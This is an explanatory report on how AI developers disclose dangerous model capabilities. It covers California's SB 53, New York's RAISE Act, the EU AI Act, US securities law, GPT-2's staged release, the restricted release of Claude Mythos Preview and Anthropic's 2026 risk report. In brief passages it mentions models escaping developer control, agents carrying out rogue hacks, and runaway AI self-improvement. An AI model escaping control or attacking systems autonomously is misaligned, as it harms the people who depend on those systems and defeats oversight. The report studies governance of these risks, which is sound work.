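| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model can break into power station software." | Drops its testing | Issues the rule |
| "We are not discussing the model's hacking ability." | Becomes suspicious and may hurry | Knows that it lacks information and can ask for it |
| "The model has little hacking ability." | Continues testing | Decides against the rule |

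The third sentence affects the rival as the developer wants, but it also leaves the power stations exposed. It is as if a police officer were standing beside Kant's murderer and asking the same question. "There's nobody here" would send the officer away too, and your friend would lose the officer's protection. The officer has done nothing to forfeit a claim to the truth, even if the murderer has no such claim.

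The developer might reply that it wanted to deceive only the rival, and that misleading the regulator was an unfortunate side effect. Many people judge side effects less harshly than deliberate harm. But the plan depends on deceiving the regulator too. The rival believes the statement partly because the developer made it in public, where regulators rely on such statements and might punish a lie. If the regulator openly doubted the statement, the rival would doubt it too.

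The wrong would be smaller if the false claim were about the model's ability to solve chess puzzles, because nobody needs that information to protect themselves or others. If the developer could deceive the rival alone, it would have to justify only that deception, and the comparison with the murderer would be more useful.

The developer could also publish the false sentence and tell the regulator the truth privately, if it had a secure way to do so. The regulator could then issue the rule, but the power companies would want to know why they had to disconnect their software. The regulator would have to contradict the developer in a way the rival could learn about, refuse to explain, or join in the deception.

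## What the law requires developers to disclose

A developer that falsely and publicly denies its model can break into power station software may be breaking the law as well as wronging the people who rely on the denial. California, the European Union and US securities law each require some disclosures, and New York's rules start on January 1, 2027, but no single law makes developers tell the public everything their models can do. The US government also runs a voluntary scheme, whose terms it keeps secret.

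Suppose the hypothetical developer's new model breaks into its target without human help in 82% of trials on a hacking test, and real attacks of this kind could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer could report 60% instead, say nothing, or publish a report with the figure blacked out and a note that it was redacted.

### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The threshold for models is based on computing rather than ability, so the law doesn't cover a very capable model trained with less computing.

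The law bans "materially false or misleading" claims by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risk that its models pose, or about how it manages that risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

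- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Reporting 60% on the hacking test would probably break the ban. Reporting "over 60%" probably would too, because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones. A false score on an ordinary programming test probably wouldn't break it, unless readers would use the score to judge a catastrophic risk. A false score for a model that only assists human hackers might not either, because a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful oversight.

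A developer doesn't break the ban if it spoke in good faith and what it said was reasonable in the situation. This protects a developer whose careful test gave the wrong result. Good faith normally requires honesty, so the exception is unlikely to cover a developer that publishes a figure it knows is false, even if it does so to prevent a race. A developer that honestly believes a low score from a careless test may also be unprotected, because its statement may not be reasonable.

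When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can omit the 82% figure but not the assessment, and a summary that made the model look weak would be misleading. Requirements like this partly answer the objection that the ban encourages silence, since a company that never mentions catastrophic risk can't mislead anyone about it. The good-faith exception should also reassure honest speakers.

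Developers do not have to publish a report on an unreleased model, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can learn about a dangerous model without rivals finding out. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, which leaves a company some room to avoid disclosure by not testing. However, the company must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses risks from internal use.

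The developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding spurring rivals is not a permitted reason, though a developer might present it as a matter of trade secrets or public safety. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years, so the 82% figure would still be on record if the attorney general investigated during that time.

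Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For any large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

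### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As of December 2026, the act isn't yet in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats almost word for word California's ban on misleading statements, good-faith exception and redaction rule.

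New York is stricter in other ways. A developer must describe its safety framework "in detail" and report on internal use every quarter unless a state office agrees to a different schedule. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, whereas California allows 15 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement with the office identifying their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The office can write further rules about what large developers report or publish, so New York could later require more than summaries without passing a new law.

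Illinois has followed with a law that takes effect in 2027. Its governor signed it in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The federal government may still disrupt that consensus. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, but an executive order alone can't repeal a state law.

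### What Europe's AI Office sees

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. A developer must keep technical documents about its model, including test results, and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must publish only a summary of the training data.

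Stricter duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

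A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. By the time a signatory puts a model on the European market, it normally gives the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities and risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can therefore check whether a low score matches what the model did. The signatory publishes only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave commercially sensitive details out of the summary, but it can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

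The code also covers the developer that leaves the tools out of a test so it can report 58%. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation so their tests don't miss what a model can do. California's law has no equally specific rule about how hard a developer must try to elicit a model's capabilities.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, that is €300 million, which should deter false answers far better than California's $1 million penalty. But the EU AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks, and most of its duties don't apply to a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

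### A federal framework that the public can't read

The voluntary review of up to 30 days before release comes from President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which Cameron (2026) described in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so on paper a developer can refuse the review. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from a statute, either an existing one, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one from Congress.

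Refusing could still hurt a developer. The same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. A White House official had told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer may be afraid to launch without the government's approval even if it doesn't formally need it.

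The administration finished the framework for this testing in early August but didn't publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework, who said it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. Models that anyone can download are exempt if a US company makes them. The same people said developers and officials might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

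If that description is right, a developer has a reason to understate its model's hacking score, because a low enough score would keep the model out of the review. But giving officials a false score would risk prosecution. A general federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government, even when the speaker was free to say nothing.

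Reporting a higher score as "over 60%" might be harder to prosecute, because the statement is misleading but true. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar law about false statements to lenders and bank regulators doesn't cover such statements. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank and later told a loan servicer he had borrowed $110,000. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether his statement was false or only misleading.

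In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether a participating developer can share its model with other governments. A bank that hears nothing about a new model therefore can't tell whether officials have tested it.

### What a developer must tell investors

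Investors have older and stronger protections. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 1942, prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling shares. It also applies to private companies, so it protects an employee who sells shares back to a privately held developer. The deception must concern a material fact, meaning one a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and the speaker must have acted deliberately, though most courts also accept recklessness.

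In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission isn't enough for a claim under the part of the rule that covers false and misleading statements. Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and it didn't discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its shares fell by about 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts, and Moab sued. The court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A child who ate a whole cake and tells the parents about having "dessert" has told a half-truth, while a child who doesn't mention the cake has made a pure omission.

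A developer that reports 60% has therefore made a misstatement, and one that says "over 60%" has probably told a half-truth. One that says nothing about hacking has made a pure omission, which the rule usually allows. A marked redaction is also usually safe. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence. But if the developer blacks out every high score and leaves the low ones, what remains could be a half-truth. Silence is also illegal if the developer buys its own shares while hiding the 82%, because a company must disclose material secrets before trading on them.

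Securities fraud can involve understatement as well as exaggeration, and understatement cheats anyone who sells. If a developer's shares trade at $40 because it reported 60%, but would trade at $50 if people knew about the 82%, an employee who sells 1,000 shares loses $10,000. The company in *Basic* also hid good news, by denying that it was discussing a merger. The people who sued had sold their shares before it announced the deal.

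A secretive AI developer might act much like Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company that drilled into a rich deposit of copper and zinc in Ontario in November 1963, then kept quiet while it bought the surrounding land. When newspapers reported rumours of a huge find the following April, the company issued a press release that called the reports exaggerated and the drilling inconclusive. Four days later it announced at least 25 million tons of ore. A federal appeals court accepted that buying the land was a legitimate business reason for the earlier silence, but not that insiders could buy shares in the meantime. Another court later found the press release misleading, and shareholders who had sold because of it won damages.

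A developer that wants to sell shares on the stock market must also file a registration statement, as Anthropic has done. The statement must include facts that the SEC's rules require, such as the main risks to the business. If it omits a required material fact, buyers can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. *Macquarie* doesn't bar these suits, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The company can black out terms of a contract that it files as an exhibit, but only if they aren't material.

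Investors who pay too little for shares because the company understated its model's abilities have usually lost nothing. But they can lose money if the hidden ability itself endangers the business. Suppose the registration statement says the model has little hacking ability, and six months later the government discovers the truth and stops sales of the model. The investors would then own shares in a company whose main product they had wrongly thought was safe from regulators.

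### The three acts compared

The table assumes that the hacking result is material and that each rule applies to the developer.

| Rule | Reports 60% | Says nothing | Blacks out the figure and says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027 | Illegal | Illegal at release if it omits the required summary; before release, it must still report internal-use assessments to the state | Legal for the listed reasons, with an explanation |
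| EU AI Act and code of practice | Illegal in what it gives the AI Office; no general ban on misleading the public | Mostly legal towards the public; illegal if the AI Office is entitled to the result | Legal in the public summary, but rarely in the AI Office's copy |
| US federal framework | A crime if it knowingly gives officials the false figure | Legal on paper, but risky | Unclear while the terms are secret |
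| Rule 10b-5 | Illegal if deliberate | Usually legal, unless the company is trading its own shares | Usually legal, unless what remains is misleading |
| Registration statement | Illegal, even if it is an honest mistake | Illegal if the SEC's rules require the fact | Not allowed for material facts |

A developer can usually keep a result from its rivals without making a false statement, because the law requires it to disclose mainly to officials and to people buying its shares.

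### Employees who know the true figure

These rules work only if someone outside the company can discover the 82% figure, and the most likely source is an employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, but not leaks to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

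SB 53 limits this protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The engineer who ran the hacking test probably qualifies, but a colleague in marketing who noticed the false figure probably doesn't. The colleague still has some protection, because SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government.

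The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the SEC can pay someone 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their tip about securities fraud leads to more than $1 million in penalties.

### Enforcement so far

Few authorities have used these powers against an AI developer, and California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, shows that California still had to decide basic matters in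 November, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

SB 53 also didn't cover the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Assembly's analysis suggests that one reason was late amendments, which limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) that California's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed a stronger bill.

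On November 17, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a team to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The SEC's early cases about AI claims concerned exaggeration. In 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

From January 1, 2027, California must produce yearly reports on the safety incidents and employee complaints it has reviewed. Officials will combine the cases and remove the names. If an employee reports that a developer understated a model's hacking score, readers may learn that someone complained but not which model the complaint was about.

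## Announcing a capability while restricting access to it

A developer with a dangerous model can tell everyone what it does but let only a few people use it. The hypothetical developer that publishes its 82% score but admits only a few users is not understating its model's capabilities. In a staged release, a developer then widens access in steps, by admitting more people or publishing larger versions of the model.

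Restricting access to a model mainly delays misuse and gives other people time to prepare. Rivals still learn from the announcement that the capability is possible. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off users later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

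### GPT-2's four stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), also described the model's failures, such as stories in which fires burned under water. Even on familiar topics, it produced reasonable text only about half the time.

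OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 without its help, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

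The plan to release the model in stages came three months later, and MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes; the two larger models, with selected partners |
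| August | 774 million | 50% | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI used the time to study how convincing the text was. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of people in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles. Cornell also asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter model.

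When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean the restriction had worked, that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous, or that OpenAI hadn't detected the misuse. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

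OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human work. It will flag 95 of the machine-written articles and 495 of the human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI concluded that people would have to combine detectors with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

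### Critics who saw a publicity stunt

According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have cited safety as a reason to keep AI work secret before OpenAI did so with GPT-2. Many researchers didn't believe OpenAI's reason. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative academic reaction, with critics claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get media coverage. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web relayed a complaint that journalists had used the large model before any outside researcher had seen it.

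Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that OpenAI wanted publicity, since it had given journalists access, and noted that a non-profit could expect publicity to bring in donations. But Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, believed the concern was sincere. OpenAI also gave readers some means of checking its claims about the model's text by publishing hundreds of unselected samples and saying how many attempts the model had needed for each showcased one. Lowe hadn't often seen other researchers do that.

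### Other groups build their own

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of the groups had set out only to study the model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how the AI field shares risky work, traces two of the replications directly to OpenAI's restrictions. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for the thesis.

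Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI wanted to study machine-written disinformation. OpenAI offered them a demonstration of one of the middle-sized GPT-2 models, but they couldn't access the weights or change how the model chose its words. They built their own model, Grover, and found that it was good at detecting the kind of fake news it could write. Graduate students at Brown University also wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get access, so they built a copy and published all of it.

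Connor Leahy, who later accused colleagues of hiding their views on AI risk, also announced a replication and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. CSET recounts that he decided to keep it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. But by November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI was finishing its staged release mainly to give the field one complete example of the process.

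### The debate over publication norms

In early March 2019, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss what researchers should publish. The guests played the review board of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough. In one scenario, the breakthrough was an AI system that finds vulnerabilities in software. Seven years later, Anthropic had to decide what to publish about such a system.

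Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, describe two lessons from the exercise. Because others may be making similar progress, a single developer probably can't prevent publication and should instead consider what people could do with a delay of a few months or years. A delay helps more when a few organisations can put the defences in place. The 20 researchers who answered a survey afterwards were divided between openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing among trusted groups, but they agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should have common rules.

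People who agree about a model's dangers can still disagree about releasing it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that someone who expects another group to publish soon will see little use in holding back. Someone else may support withholding a fairly harmless model because more dangerous ones are coming and the field needs practice. OpenAI made this second argument, which is partly why later evidence that GPT-2 was harmless doesn't settle whether OpenAI was wrong to withhold it. Lawfare also thought the episode had started a discussion the field needed, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold.

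Many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed thought outsiders need access to a model to find defences against it, and their main example was Grover. One academic disagreed, saying that giving everyone early nuclear technology wouldn't have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane was also sceptical, since websites would have to run everything through a detector and future models might write text that no detector could recognise. But Shevlane thought OpenAI had weakened its own plan by letting so few people study GPT-2, which made the extra months less useful. In April 2019 a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

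### Whether withholding GPT-2 made it more famous

CSET reports that the decision to withhold GPT-2 drew even more attention than the text it produced. An ordinary release would probably have attracted less, at least outside the field, because many news stories were about danger. It would still have been noticed, since OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance and Lowe, who had worked on similar systems, was shocked by how good the text was.

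The attention didn't necessarily speed up the race, because OpenAI had explained in its paper that GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of an earlier model trained on more data. Competitors could learn the method there without any press coverage. The restriction did cause some extra replication, since the Brown students would have had little reason to copy a model they could download. But an ordinary release would have given the model to everyone on the first day, including anyone who wanted to misuse it. To protect the model while attracting less attention, OpenAI could have given more researchers access and described the results without inviting the press.

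### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a more concrete danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An attacker needs both a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software, and an exploit, which is a way of using that weakness to do something the software's owner doesn't want, such as taking control of a computer.

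Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. Google was also a launch partner, so the restriction didn't keep the model from every rival.

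The announcement said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
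- Several flaws in the core of Linux, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches, which would show that Anthropic already had the description in April. A match wouldn't show how serious the flaw is or how much human help the model had.

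That gap bothered sceptics. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quotes one who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the human role was unclear. According to Ding, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Altman had a competing product to sell, and even if he was right about the marketing, the danger could still be real. Willison (2026) took Anthropic's side the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

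Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon provided an outside check. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported the institute's finding that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. In May the institute tested a newer version on two simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that the newer version completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

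### What Epoch AI found

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

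Some people had argued that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI traced this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models, because both scored near the maximum. Mythos Preview therefore looked less capable than it was, which could have happened without anyone understating its capabilities.

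Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. It counted serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking for them. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on an old model and finds 10 flaws, then spends $40,000 on a new one and finds 36. Its count rises by 260%, but it finds slightly fewer flaws per dollar.

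The companies' accounts don't resolve this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, but the model didn't find any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but that included work by OpenAI's models. The startup AISLE claimed even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that those models could have done the same work.

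The clearest evidence against a leap in capability came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Claude Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl was an unusually hard test, though, since its maintainers had presumably already fixed the easier flaws those tools found.

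Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking ability was more than hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. These improvements could still save security staff a great deal of time. They also come partly from the model's skill with exploits, because exploiting a suspected flaw shows that it is real. That skill had worried Anthropic most, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, called it one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

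### From April to July

OpenAI had been running a programme since February that gave trusted security professionals access to its models' hacking abilities, and it expanded the programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement. On June 9 Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and sent high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lifted some of those safeguards for trusted partners, according to the third-party website mythos.one.

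On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably the ones it had released three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on July 1. It could withdraw and restore the models because customers used them through hosted services. No government could have withdrawn GPT-2 this way after November 2019, when OpenAI released the full model for download, because people had their own copies.

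The April announcement clearly started the work of Anthropic's partners, who needed the model to do it. It also seems to have contributed to President Trump's order of June 2, though officials also heard about the model privately. Its effect on OpenAI is less certain, because OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme and may have planned to expand it anyway. GPT-5.5 was ready for comparison within about a month, which is probably too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response.

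Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 fits that plan. The withdrawal is harder to trace to the April announcement. Two months of hearing about AI hacking probably made officials quicker to intervene, but the immediate change was that the public could use such a model. If Anthropic had said nothing in April and released the same models in June, the government might have reacted just as strongly, or more strongly because it had less warning.

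### Comparing the two announcements

OpenAI described GPT-2's writing accurately but had weak evidence that the model was dangerous. It had shown that GPT-2 could write convincing text, but not that a shortage of such text was holding back people who wanted to spread fake news. Anthropic could point to working attacks on real software. Its claim about exploits held up, but its claim of a leap in finding flaws went beyond the public evidence. Both companies' claims would have been easier to judge if they had separated what a model could do from how much difference it would make. Anthropic could have done this by giving an older model the same budget and reporting how many flaws each model found.

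OpenAI held back its full model for almost nine months, and Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public for nine weeks. The shorter delay was probably more useful, because a company that learns of a software flaw can fix it, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. There was no similar fix for readers' susceptibility to fake news, and the detector OpenAI built wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Still, the partners in Project Glasswing had a head start that smaller companies didn't share. A hospital running its own old software gained little from an early warning unless someone helped it to act.

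Rivals copied the caution as well as the capability. After GPT-2, Hugging Face and the group behind Grover explicitly adopted staged release, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. In 2026 OpenAI's expanded programme also gave a powerful capability to selected users. OpenAI may have been competing with Anthropic for the same customers, but competing to equip defenders first is different from cutting safety tests. Neither case shows a rival dropping its precautions because of the announcement.

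OpenAI did lose some credibility among researchers over GPT-2, although CSET says that people working on AI policy mostly welcomed its caution. OpenAI had said that it was unsure about its decision, but people remembered a more dramatic version, and some later applied it to a different company's model. On April 8, 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, a user called surprisetalk (2026) posted a seven-year-old article on Hacker News under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. A commenter complained that AI companies had been overhyping their models for years.

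It is hard to measure how much trust Anthropic lost, because some people doubted it from the start and no survey compared trust before and after the announcement. The podcast host Rob Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model a few days after it was announced. In a later response to critics, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%. Anthropic could answer such doubts better than OpenAI could in 2019 because it had results from independent tests, but most of them arrived after readers had formed a first impression. A developer could publish such results on the day it announces a restricted model if it arranges outside testing beforehand.

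## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and the outside review of it

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, an outside reviewer, could compare this wording with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its best estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than 2. Outsiders rarely get to make this comparison. The difference between the two versions is small, but it makes it hard to tell whether the public sentence was careful or understated.

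### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had by July 15. One of its main subjects was AI that does AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's software.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the passages that explain why this worried the company. Anthropic's greatest fear was a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI, with an effect like scaling up the work between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. Its safety policy sets a far lower threshold, which Anthropic crosses when automation has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. The company described crossing it as a potential early warning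 and said it wouldn't prove the danger had arrived.

Crossing the threshold would still have consequences, because Anthropic had listed measures it planned to finish by then. These included ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz thought the company wasn't close to finishing all of them.

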